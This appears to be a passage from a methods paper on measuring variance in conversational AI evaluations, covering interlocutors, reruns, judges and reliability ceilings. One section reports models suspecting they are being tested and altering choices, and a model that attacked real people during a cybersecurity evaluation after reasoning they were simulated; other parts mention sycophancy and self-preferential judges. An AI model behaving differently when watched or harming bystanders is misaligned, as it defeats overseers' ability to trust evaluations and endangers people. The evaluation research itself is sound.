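*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of how differently two people can fare with the same model. In each of its 909 conversations, one of 107 people worked with one of nine assistants on a maths problem or a document, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. Sometimes two people happened to have the same assistant and the same problem or topic. Among 186 such pairs writing documents, 78.5% gave different ratings, and 41.9% differed by more than one point. Among 34 pairs doing maths, the figures were 85.3% and 55.9%.

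It is unclear how much of this is an interlocutor effect, because each person rated their own conversation. Suppose Ana rates an assistant 4 and Ben rates it 7. Ana may have had a worse conversation, or she may be a more severe rater. If they also rated each other's transcripts, the two explanations would give different results:

| Explanation | Ana rates her own | Ben rates his own | Ana rates Ben's | Ben rates Ana's |
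|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is more severe | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Ana's conversation was worse | 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

With only the first two ratings, a person's effect as a partner is mixed with their effect as a rater, and so are the interactions of each effect with the assistant. If Ana rates one assistant unusually low, it may have behaved badly with her, or she may dislike a style it uses with everyone. Medical exams can have the same problem when the actor who plays the patient also fills in the checklist on the student.

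In 35.3% of the maths pairs in SimulatorArena, one person reached the correct answer and the other didn't, a result that doesn't depend on how severely anyone rates. Differences in the two people's maths ability probably explain part of this, and chance may explain some of it, since the person who failed could have succeeded on a second attempt.

To separate the roles of partner and rater, an evaluator can have each person talk to every model, save the transcripts and give them to a different group of raters. Each rater should score conversations from many people, and several raters should score each conversation. The evaluator can estimate a person's effect as a partner from their average score across raters, and a rater's severity from the average score they give across conversations. Participants can still rate their own conversations, but the evaluator should analyse those ratings separately.

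Participants' own ratings are useful for some claims and not others. They are the natural measure of user satisfaction, but a poor measure of sycophancy, because people may enjoy being flattered. Participants can also miss errors, since a customer can't check the database to see whether the agent changed the right order. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures. The benchmark's answers also contain known errors, so the participants will sometimes have been right.

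*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) is the human study that comes closest to fully crossing people with models. The researchers invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a Llama model, without knowing which was which, on up to four subjects, such as a controversial issue or their emotional wellbeing. One version was generic, one had a prompt describing the participant, one was trained on everybody's earlier ratings, and one had training that also adapted it to the individual. The two trained versions received the best ratings. They were also more sycophantic, and Kirk and colleagues found that people rewarded this.

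The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated participants ranked the four versions in roughly the same order as people did. But they predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow, and they differed from one another much less than people do. In the score model's terms, the simulation recovered the model effect, m, but lost much of what was particular to each person and model, mu. SimulatorArena's best simulators also matched people well on average ratings, with rank correlations of 0.77 for maths and 0.70 for documents across groups of conversations that shared an assistant and a type of task. Dou and colleagues built those simulators' user profiles from the same human conversations they were trying to match, which may have made the task easier.

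These results support using simulated users to rank models for an average user, at least when the models differ clearly. They give much less support to claims about how a model treats a particular person. Even PRISM-X can't isolate σ²(mu), because its participants were also the raters.

### Interviewers and partners in language tests

In spoken language tests, a candidate's score may depend on who asks the questions, even when someone else does the scoring. Researchers who study these tests have long called this problem the "interlocutor effect".

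Brown and Hill's *Interviewer style and candidate performance in the IELTS oral interview* separated the effects of interviewers from those of raters in IELTS, an English test that many applicants to foreign universities take. Each of 32 candidates had two interviews, each with a different interviewer from a group of six, and four raters then scored each recording. The researchers used a Rasch model, which places candidates, interviewers and raters on a single log-odds scale, to estimate how difficult each interviewer was after allowing for the raters' severity.

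The difficulty of the interviewers ranged from −0.86 to +0.75, a gap of 1.61. The odds of receiving the higher of two adjacent marks were therefore about five times greater with the easiest interviewer than with the hardest. One candidate's scores differed by a full band on a scale from 0 to 9. Among the 15 candidates whose two interviewers were not adjacent in difficulty, 11 scored higher with the easier one, two scored the same with both and two scored higher with the harder one. The harder interviewers interrupted, disagreed and asked more challenging questions, while the easier ones asked simpler questions and changed the subject more often.

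These estimates are uncertain because there were only six interviewers. The two exceptions might be due to chance, or they might be people who do better when challenged, which would be an interaction effect. In 2003 Brown published a closer study of one candidate with two interviewers. Son (2016), in *Interaction in a paired oral assessment*, cites it as part of the evidence that interviewers affect an interview through rapport, the order of topics and the signals they give while listening.

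Having someone other than the interlocutor rate the conversation doesn't remove the interlocutor effect, and may hide some of it. Brown and Hill describe a 1993 study of the Occupational English Test in which Lumley and McNamara found that raters gave candidates higher marks when rapport with the interviewer seemed poor, apparently to compensate for a difficult partner. McNamara and Lumley (1997), in *The effect of interlocutor and assessment mode variables in overseas assessments*, examined a version of the same test in which trained native speakers held the conversations abroad and a small central team scored the recordings. Even in that arrangement, a rater who hears both speakers can make allowances. An AI judge that reads the whole transcript could likewise make allowances for a model with an abusive user.

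Tests in which two candidates talk to each other have given more reassuring results. In a 2009 study, Davis had 20 Chinese learners of English take a test twice, once with a partner of similar ability and once with a partner of different ability. The partner's ability made no difference to average scores. Son repeated the experiment with 24 Korean students. The weaker students averaged 14.9 out of 25 with a similar partner and 15.2 with a stronger one, while the stronger students averaged 22.5 either way.

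Individual scores changed more than these averages did. Changes ranged from −35% to +11% in Son's study and from −50% to +21% in Davis's, though some of this variation would have occurred with the same partner on another day. The correlation between Son's two sets of scores was 0.94, but it was inflated because Son left out students of middling ability. Adding much weaker models to an evaluation inflates correlations in the same way. After removing the difference between the high- and low-ability groups, the correlation within them is about 0.8.

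The two lines of research are compatible. Brown and Hill compared individual interviewers, while Davis and Son compared partners by one characteristic, their ability in English. If patience matters and ability doesn't, partners could have large effects that wouldn't show up in a comparison by ability. Likewise, the small differences between countries in the study by Seshadri and colleagues don't show that individual chatbot users have little effect.

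### Whether a score can belong to one speaker

Some of this research supports a more basic objection to scoring one speaker in a conversation. Each speaker responds to the other, so the quality of the conversation is a joint product. On this view, no separate share of the score is due to the model, just as no separate share of a rectangle's area is due to its width, because an extra centimetre of width adds more area to a tall rectangle than to a short one.

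The objection is correct about a single conversation, but researchers use generalizability theory to estimate how scores change, on average, when one model replaces another and the partners stay the same. The same comparison works for rectangles. With heights of 2, 4 and 6, a width of 3 gives an average area of 12, and a width of 5 gives an average of 20. The difference of 8 is due to width alone, although no single rectangle's area can be divided between width and height.

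Brown and Hill's Rasch analysis similarly adjusts its estimate of a candidate's ability for the difficulty of the interviewers. It assumes that a hard interviewer is equally hard for every candidate. A crossed design doesn't need that assumption, because every model talks to the same partners.

A comparison of models by their average scores across conversation partners must meet two conditions. First, the models must have the same partners, or the evaluator must assign partners at random, as Dou and colleagues did with their assistants. Records of ordinary use don't meet this condition because people choose their own chatbot, and one chatbot's users may be more patient than another's. Second, the partners must represent the people the claim is about, because a different mix of users can change even the ranking of models. A model's average score with cooperative simulated users is a real property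 of the model, but it may differ from its average score with its customers.

Even a representative average isn't enough to support a claim about how a model treats one particular person. For that claim, the evaluator needs to measure the pair of model and user, including their interaction.

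## Occasion effects: repeats, rewordings and changes over time

The same model can get different scores with the same simulated user in the same scenario. The last term of the score model, o(mus), represents this difference as the effect of the occasion. An evaluator can repeat a test in several ways, but some apparent repeats are new scenarios.

| What changes | What variation it captures | How to count it |
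|---|---|---|
| Nothing (an identical rerun) | Chance in the words that the target model and the interlocutor choose | Occasion |
| The wording of the prompt, but not its meaning | Sensitivity to phrasing and format | Occasion |
| The situation, within the same topic | How far the behaviour depends on circumstances | Scenario |
| The date | Updates to the target model, interlocutor or judge, plus chance | Occasion, if the target model is still the same version |
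| The point in a conversation at which the judge scores it | The build-up of pressure, trust or mistakes | Neither: a fixed condition of the test |

In psychology, test–retest reliability is agreement between identical reruns of a test, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between differently worded versions of it. Language models can have very low parallel-forms reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an experiment in which relabelling the options in a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. In other studies it reviews, trivial formatting changes moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Most of these tests used single prompts with no interlocutor.

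Rerunning a conversation with the same setup still changes some of the wording, because the interlocutor writes new messages each time, but the system prompt usually stays the same word for word. If one phrase in the system prompt makes a model unusually deferential, the model will look consistently deferential across reruns, and only rewording the prompt would reveal that the phrase is the cause.

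A rewording has to leave the situation unchanged. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites a test of whether GPT-4 could work out what another person believes. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story put an object *on* a box instead of *in* it. Only one word changed, but an object on a box is in plain view, so the change created a new scenario.

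A later reply in the same conversation is not a repeat of the first, because it depends on the replies before it and can differ systematically. In the tests of self-preferential bias by Gupta and colleagues, models tended to show less bias when the conversation went beyond one turn, which gave them a chance to take back a biased first answer. But in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that more turns can also make models less reliable. They gave 17 models clinical questions, with the possible answers spread over several turns instead of presented all together. Accuracy, and the models' ability to hold back from wrong suggestions, fell by up to 30% on average. Models that had at first declined to answer went on to accept wrong suggestions about as often as correct ones. A score therefore applies only to conversations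 of about the length tested.

### Mistaking reruns for scenarios

Suppose an evaluator holds 500 conversations with a model, which flatters the user in half of them. A single yes-or-no result then has a variance of 0.25. Suppose 0.10 of this comes from differences between scenarios and 0.15 from chance within them. The standard error of the flattery rate depends on how the evaluator divided up the 500 conversations:

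500 scenarios, one run each: √(0.10/500 + 0.15/500) = 2.2 points

20 scenarios, 25 runs each: √(0.10/20 + 0.15/500) = 7.3 points

An evaluator who runs 20 scenarios 25 times each but analyses the results as 500 independent conversations will report an error of 2.2 points, less than a third of the true error.

The reverse mistake is to treat differences between scenarios as chance. A model that always flatters novelists and never flatters accountants is consistent. But if the evaluator runs each scenario only once and looks at the overall spread, this model looks as erratic as one that flatters everybody half the time. The two models need different fixes, and the evaluator can distinguish them only by rerunning the same scenario.

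### Why reruns of a conversation diverge

Chance affects only one reply in a single-question test, but in a conversation, a chance difference in an early reply can change the user's next message and cause reruns to diverge.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reruns diverge. The researchers took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, such as a maths problem about a boy making snowballs, and split each into pieces. Fifteen models received each instruction either all at once or in pieces from a simulated user. GPT-4o-mini played this user, revealing at most one piece per turn and choosing it to suit the conversation so far. The researchers ran every combination ten times, so they varied the model, the scenario and the run but kept the same interlocutor.

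Models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces rather than all at once. Laban and colleagues divided this loss into two parts. "Aptitude", the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, fell by 16%. "Unreliability", the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, rose by 112%, to about 50 points out of 100. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the increase in unreliability, and splitting it further made little difference.

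Lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0, which makes its wording less random, cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when it received the full instruction, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when the user revealed the instruction in pieces. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability didn't fall at all with the instruction in pieces. About 30 points remained even when the researchers also set the user's temperature to 0. In practice, models aren't perfectly deterministic at that setting, and one changed word can alter everything that follows.

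Early mistakes also persisted. The models often attempted a full answer before they had all the information, and then relied on that answer. When the user repeated every piece of information at the end of the conversation, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored when it received everything at the start.

### The variance of a yes-or-no result

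If a behaviour appears with probability p, its variance from run to run is p(1 − p), which falls from its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.09 at p = 0.1. Rare behaviour can still be hard to detect despite its low variance. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in ten, five reruns will miss it 59% of the time.

The formula also changes how we should interpret the result from Laban and colleagues, because a general fall in the chance of success can look like a pure loss of reliability. *SeDT* (2026), which proposes a way to make models more reliable over several turns, describes the problem as an "unreliability explosion" rather than a collapse in aptitude. But four of the six tasks were pass or fail, and the average score fell from about 90 to 65. If every instruction had the average chance of success, that fall alone would raise the run variance from 0.09 to 0.23. An instruction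 with a 65% chance of success will usually produce at least two passes and two failures in ten runs. By the researchers' definitions, its aptitude is then a perfect 100 and its unreliability is also 100. The result does rule out the explanation that the models simply became unable to solve certain instructions, because they would then have failed those instructions in every run.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern on Bloom's ten-point scale. They ran each of 50 scenarios five times and compared the spread of the five scores with their average. Scenarios with a very high or very low average varied little, and those in the middle varied most. The low variation at the ends is partly guaranteed by the scale, because five scores can only average close to 1 if nearly all of them are 1. A scenario could also average 5 by scoring 5 every time, but mid-range scenarios tended to be unstable,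 with small differences in the conversation moving the score up or down. Repeat runs of these scenarios will often fall on different sides of the cut-off of 7 that Bloom uses for its elicitation rate.

The researchers saw the same pattern among five altered versions of each of ten scenarios. The spread among versions includes chance as well as any effect of the alterations, so it doesn't show that the alterations mattered.

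As a result, σ²(o) averages over models and scenarios with quite different amounts of noise. With equal numbers of reruns, a model that shows a behaviour half the time will have a less precise score than one that almost never shows it.

### Trials and scenarios in EVA-Bench

The most detailed evidence on repeated conversations comes from voice agents, AI systems that handle phone calls. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) at the software company ServiceNow tested 12 of them in *EVA-Bench*. A simulated caller with a synthetic voice asks the agent for help with a flight, an IT problem or a personnel matter at a healthcare organization. The caller follows a decision tree that specifies which offers to accept.

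For their analysis of reliability, the researchers used four agents, all 213 scenarios and five trials of each, where a trial is one run of the conversation. That makes 4,260 conversations. An AI judge scored each conversation three times on the measures that needed a judge, and a program calculated the others. The analysis therefore varied the agent, scenario, trial and repeat judgement, but used the same caller system throughout. The researchers then divided up the variance for each agent separately. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages among the agents:

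| Measure | Scenario | Trial | Repeat judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 33–47 | 53–67 | none |
| Authentication of the caller | 12–30 | 70–88 | none |
| Conversation completion | 0–15 | 85–100 | none |
| Turn-taking | 7–22 | 78–93 | none |
| Faithfulness to policies and facts | 21–42 | 40–65 | 14–21 |
| Progress of the conversation | 4–21 | 54–59 | 23–37 |
| Conciseness | 8–26 | 42–57 | 30–38 |
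| Transcription of key details (two agents) | 20–26 | 68–72 | 6–8 |
| Accuracy of the agent's speech | 0–21 | 69–80 | 10–28 |

Results varied more between trials than between scenarios on all nine measures. The only exception for an individual agent was the faithfulness of GPT-Realtime-1.5, where scenarios accounted for 41.9% of the variation and trials for 40.4%.

The variation between trials comes from both the agent and the caller, whose words and voice also vary, although Bogavelli and colleagues attribute it to the agent's own randomness. It may also be smaller than it would be with real customers, because the caller had a decision tree to follow and the researchers automatically replaced the 12% of trials in which the caller made an error.

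The percentages describe single conversations, and the relative contributions of scenarios and trials change when scores are averaged. For one agent, scenarios account for 47% of the variance in task completion and trials for 53%. Its average score covers 213 scenarios and 1,065 trials, so the error variance of that average is proportional to 47/213 for scenarios and 53/1,065 for trials. About four-fifths of it comes from the choice of scenarios, even though trials contribute more variance in a single conversation.

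The analysis treated each agent separately, so its scenario percentages combine σ²(s), the difficulty that all agents share, with σ²(ms), the interaction of model and scenario. In a further analysis, the researchers compared the four agents on the same scenarios, using 22 combinations of measure and subject area. The interaction accounted for 4% to 18% of the variance, with a median of 11%. It was statistically significant in all 22 combinations and larger than the shared difficulty in 15. Scenarios that are hard for one agent are therefore often manageable for another, and repeating the same few scenarios won't produce a ranking that holds for new scenarios.

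Task completion in the healthcare scenarios shows the cost of relying on reruns. The model accounts for 16.0% of the variance, the interaction for 13.9% and the residual for 49.1%. With 50 conversations per agent, the generalizability coefficient is

10 scenarios, five trials each: 16.0 / (16.0 + 13.9/10 + 49.1/50) = 0.87

50 scenarios, one trial each: 16.0 / (16.0 + 13.9/50 + 49.1/50) = 0.93

The figure of 16.0% comes from only four agents, so the difference between the two designs is more informative than either coefficient.

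Bogavelli and colleagues used five trials per scenario for their main comparison and three for tests with accents and background noise. They justified these numbers by repeatedly drawing smaller sets from the five trials. For task completion, 95% of the resulting averages fell in a range 0.085 wide with one trial per scenario and 0.034 wide with three. Agents differed by 0.1 to 0.6 on the main pass-or-fail measures, so they judged three trials sufficient.

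These ranges are too narrow because, as in SimpleAudit's reruns, the smaller sets overlap with the five trials that make up the reference score. Correcting for the overlap gives about 0.054 for three new trials and 0.042 for five. The tests with accents and noise also used only 90 of the scenarios, which widens the range for three trials to about 0.08. Three trials are therefore enough to detect most of the gaps between agents, but not the smallest.

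Some claims are about how consistently a system performs. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed every accuracy check in 47% of conversations. It passed at least one of five trials in 71% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing five in a row averaged 28%. The 28% matters more to a company that needs the agent to handle the same request correctly every time. If all scenarios had been equally difficult for the agent, it would have had a 96% chance of passing at least one trial and a 2% chance of passing all five, so the scenarios clearly differed in difficulty too.

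### Reruns that are copies

All these calculations assume that each rerun produces a new response. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that this can be false. Anand had nine AI judges score answers from dozens of AI systems three times each, and sent the requests through a gateway, a service that relays requests to AI models. The gateway stored each response and returned it whenever the same request was repeated. At first, 99.8% of the repeated judgements were byte-identical stored responses, so the noise component came out as zero and the judges looked perfectly consistent. Anand detected the fault because the study had logged an identifier for every response.

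The same fault could affect a whole conversation. If both the target model's and the interlocutor's requests go through such a gateway, every rerun will replay the first conversation. If only the target model's requests do, the interlocutor will soon write something different, and the target model's later replies will be new. The measured noise will then be too small but not zero, which makes the fault harder to notice.

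Copies of one conversation make its chance variation look like a permanent peculiarity of that model with that interlocutor in that scenario, so the variation is counted in σ²(mus) instead of σ²(o). The evaluator may also count 25 copies as 25 runs. To prevent this, evaluators can turn off response storage, check the identifiers or add something unique to each request, as Gupta and colleagues did when they asked judges to rescore the same transcripts.

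### Later dates and silent updates

Reruns on the same afternoon can't show whether a score will hold three months later. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, and Lin's workflow paper lists these updates among the causes of results that nobody can reproduce. Lin advises researchers to record the provider, version and date of their queries, and to limit their claims to the versions and dates they tested.

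If a claim is about a particular version of the target model, an update produces a new model to measure. If the claim is about the service that customers will use over the coming year, updates are a source of variation that the evaluator should sample.

An update to the simulated user or the judge is easier to overlook. If a model's sycophancy score falls from 40 in March to 30 in June, the model may have improved, or the company behind the simulated user may have made that user gentler. The evaluator can check by testing a second target model on both dates, one whose downloaded weights cannot have changed. If its score also falls by 10 points, the likely cause is the interlocutor or the judge. The check is imperfect because a gentler user may affect the two models differently.

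### When the model suspects a test

All these repeats take place inside a test. If a model behaves differently when it suspects one, they will all have the same bias.

Models now often suspect that they are being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic tried to measure whether it does, using tools that read a model's internal activity, and cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) discusses the results. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found that treating the situation as a test had shaped a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. As cheema points out, these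 percentages don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

An invented example shows why more repeats can't help. Suppose a model's sycophancy score is 10 when it suspects a test and 30 when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test conversations and 5% of real ones, its averages are

In tests: 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 30 = 10.8

In real use: 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 30 = 29.0

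A thousand reruns would establish the 10.8 very precisely, but the variance components would not show that the model behaves differently in real conversations, because the study contains none. In generalizability theory, test conversations and real ones are not exchangeable for this model, so they don't belong to the same universe. They would be exchangeable in this respect if the model behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, a property that cheema calls evaluation invariance.

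Suspicion can also distort comparisons between models. Only four of the 16 models in the Bloom comparison repeatedly showed signs of suspecting a test. If suspicion makes those four behave better, they will look better than the other 12 even if all 16 behave alike in real use. A test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides slight evidence for this effect. When Gupta and colleagues removed conversations that showed strong signs of suspicion or had other flaws, such as a lack of realism, the measured rate of self-preferential bias rose slightly.

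Evaluators should still consider what a model does when it suspects a test, because models can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

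To generalize from tests to real use, an evaluator needs to know how often the model suspects it is being tested, both in tests and in real use, and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Rerunning the same test measures neither of these in real use.

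## Judge effects and how many raters are needed

The judge's influence on a score is easier to study than the interlocutor's, because several judges can score the same saved transcript.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five language models answer the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, a general test of chat ability. The same five models then judged all the answers. These are some of the average scores, out of 10:

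| Model answering | Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judge: Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 7.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.16 | 5.99 | 8.02 |

Claude scores all three models about 1.2 points lower than Gemini does, so the gaps between the models hardly change. This is a main effect of the judge. Qwen rates itself level with Gemini, although the other two judges put it 2.7 points behind. This is an interaction between model and judge. Qwen may favour its own answers, or it may be poor at telling good answers from bad ones, since it gives all three models about 8.

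A judge can also give the same transcript different scores on different readings. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that AI judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time and with other judges 76%. Gupta and colleagues had several models score the same Bloom transcripts five times each. The Claude models were very consistent, and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially in tests of self-preservation.

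These faults need different remedies. One possible remedy is paired comparison, in which the judge sees two models' responses together and chooses the better one.

| Fault | Extra repeats by the same judge | Extra judges | Paired comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh to every model | No effect | Averages out | Removes it |
| Favours some models | No effect | Averages out, unless the judges share the preference | Removes only the part due to how judges use the scale |
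| Contradicts itself | Averages out | Averages out | No reliable effect |

A judge's harshness doesn't affect a ranking if the same judges score every model. A judge's inconsistency with itself averages out over scenarios, so in a large test it's usually the least of the three problems. In Kishore's simulated data, five ratings by one AI model raised reliability only from 0.74 to 0.78, while one rating from each of three AI models raised it to 0.87.

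A consistent judge can still be wrong, so Gupta and colleagues also tested Bloom's judges against human scores. They scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 models judge the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With so few transcripts, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1's correlation is wide, from about 0.74 to 0.93. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most often about very low and very high scores.

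This check can't detect a judge that scores every transcript one point higher than people do. Such a judge would still have a perfect rank correlation with them, but it would raise Bloom's elicitation rate. The check also doesn't test whether the judge favours particular target models, which would require comparing the judge with people separately for each model.

### The reliability ceiling

The formula for relative error works for judges as it does for interlocutors. Let j stand for the judge, and suppose that every judge scores every model in every scenario, nᵣ times each:

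σ²(δ) = σ²(ms)/nₛ + σ²(mj)/nⱼ + σ²(msj)/(nₛnⱼ) + σ²(e)/(nₛnⱼnᵣ)

Adding scenarios shrinks every term except σ²(mj)/nⱼ. With one judge and unlimited scenarios, only σ²(mj) is left, and the reliability of the ranking approaches

Eρ² → σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mj)]

This is the reliability ceiling for a single judge. If the judge's particular likes and dislikes vary as much as the models do, the ceiling is 0.5, however many transcripts the judge rates.

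To find how many judges a target reliability R requires, start with how much error it allows. Rearranging the formula for Eρ² shows that the error variance can be at most σ²(m)(1 − R)/R. For a target of 0.8, a common standard, that is a quarter of σ²(m). The scenarios use up part of this allowance, and the judges have to fit into the rest:

nⱼ ≥ [σ²(mj) + σ²(msj)/nₛ + σ²(e)/(nₛnᵣ)] / [σ²(m)(1 − R)/R − σ²(ms)/nₛ]

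The top line is the error with a single judge, and the bottom line is the allowance left after the scenarios' share. If the bottom line is zero or negative, no number of judges is enough. With unlimited scenarios and a single-judge ceiling of C, the formula becomes

nⱼ ≥ [R/(1 − R)] × [(1 − C)/C]

The same error variance gives the minimum detectable difference (MDD), the smallest gap between two models' scores that chance is unlikely to explain:

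MDD = 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

The 2 accounts for error in both models' scores. The scores of two equally good models will differ by more than the MDD only about 5% of the time. The name is a little misleading, because a test will detect a true difference of exactly this size only half the time. A true difference has to be about 1.4 times the MDD to be detected 80% of the time.

### Nine judges and 42 systems

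Anand measured these quantities with about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). Nine AI judges each scored the answers three times, from 0 to 5, using one general rubric. The questions came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a new set, for which Anand kept only questions where a separate judge had given different systems clearly different scores. The study had no interlocutor. Each system normally answered each question once, so σ²(ms) includes chance variation in the answers.

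Six of the nine judges were current models from two companies. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy of one of the six, reached through a different provider. Anand added these three to see how much the choice of judge matters. The table shows how many judges are needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions and three repeats.

| Questions | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
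|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| New set | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

With all nine judges, none of the four estimated ceilings reaches 0.8, although Arena-Hard's 95% interval extends to 0.86. With the six current judges, three of the four ceilings do. Anand treats the six-judge estimates as the main result, since nobody would choose a deliberately weak judge. A ceiling therefore depends on which judges count as acceptable as well as on the benchmark, and a published reliability means little unless the researchers say which judges they would have accepted.

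With 30 questions, one judge and one run, the minimum detectable difference was between 0.58 and 1.24 points on the 0–5 scale. Anand compared this with 60 improvements reported in published papers, which had a median of 0.28 points. The fairest comparison uses the 17 measured on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points, and all were below the 0.54 points that a single judge could detect with MT-Bench's full 80 questions. These improvements may still be real, but a single-judge test of this kind could not reliably distinguish them from error.

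### Why MT-Bench needs 25 judges

A ceiling of 0.60 requires 25 judges because the test has only 30 questions. With unlimited questions, three would be enough, since the formula gives 4 × (0.4/0.6) = 2.7.

For MT-Bench, Anand reports variances of 0.044 between systems, 0.286 for the interaction of system and question, and 0.267 for the interaction of system, question and judge. The ceiling of 0.60 implies that σ²(mj) is about 0.029, and the other published results imply that σ²(e) is about 0.10. The calculation for a reliability of 0.8 is then

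Error allowed: 0.044/4 = 0.0110

Error from 30 questions: 0.286/30 = 0.0095

Left for the judges: 0.0015

Error with one judge: 0.029 + 0.267/30 + 0.10/90 = 0.039

Judges needed: 0.039/0.0015 = 26

The answer differs slightly from Anand's 25 because these components are rounded. The questions use up 87% of the allowance, so the judges have to be extremely precise to fit into what is left. A few more questions make a great difference:

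| Questions | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 25 | No number is enough |
| 30 | 25 |
| 40 | 10 |
| 60 | 6 |
| 80 | 5 |
| 120 | 4 |
| Unlimited | 3 |

Anand advises benchmark designers to spend on judges before questions, which is right for someone with hundreds of questions and one judge. But an evaluator with 30 MT-Bench questions would do better to double them than to add another 19 judges. Conversational evaluations often have few scenarios, and SimpleAudit's main test had only eight.

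### Rubrics and paired comparisons

Improving the rubric can help more than adding judges. Anand repeated the MT-Bench test with the benchmark's own instructions, its 1–10 scale and its reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding. On the systems, questions and judges common to both versions, the share of variance due to systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. The ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Three things changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show which helped. Reference answers may matter most for questions with a correct answer, in which case a test of sycophancy would gain less.

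Paired comparisons raised the ceiling further. Four judges compared each of 12 systems with the same opponent, GPT-4o mini, on 24 questions. The ceiling was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000), so one judge was enough.

The likely reason is that judges use scales differently. Suppose one judge gives models A and B scores of 2 and 4, while another gives them 3.5 and 4. Both prefer B, but the gaps differ, so the analysis counts part of the difference as an interaction between model and judge. This disagreement disappears if the judges only say which model is better. Scales can also hide differences that a judge would notice in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that on a five-point scale, two responses of different quality may both receive a 4.

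The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Anand's paired test used fewer judges and systems than the main study, and ordinary scoring with the six current judges already reached 0.929 on one set of questions. Paired comparisons also introduce an order bias. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw their answer first, and one system won 25 points more often. Evaluators therefore need to run every comparison in both orders. Even then, the minimum detectable difference with one judge was 19.1 percentage points for 30 questions and 10.1 for 500, because a win or a loss carries little information.

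The two methods can also rank answers differently. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI judges scored each answer twice and compared answers directly. The answer with the higher average score was often not the one the judge preferred in the direct comparison.

Paired comparisons have two further drawbacks for conversations. The user will have said different things to each model, so the judge has to decide whether a model gave way because it was weak or because its user pushed harder. Paired comparisons also can't show whether a model confirms delusions in fewer than one conversation in a hundred, because the better of two models may still be unsafe.

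### Similar models and longer conversations

All these ceilings depend on how different the models are. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the systems' share of the variance fell to 1.9% on the new set and 2.8% on MT-Bench, but was still 15.7% on Arena-Hard. The true scores of adjacent systems in the top ten differed by only about 0.01 points, and one judge put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time. Using three judges hardly helped, so it is usually sensible to treat models that close as tied.

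Anand counts different prompt configurations of the same model as separate systems. Treating the model itself as the object of measurement instead lowers MT-Bench's ceiling with nine judges from 0.600 to 0.404.

Anand's questions are mostly short prompts, so these figures don't transfer directly to long, adaptive conversations. In such conversations, the interlocutor adds variance, and judges may disagree more about twenty turns than about one answer, but they also have more evidence about the model.

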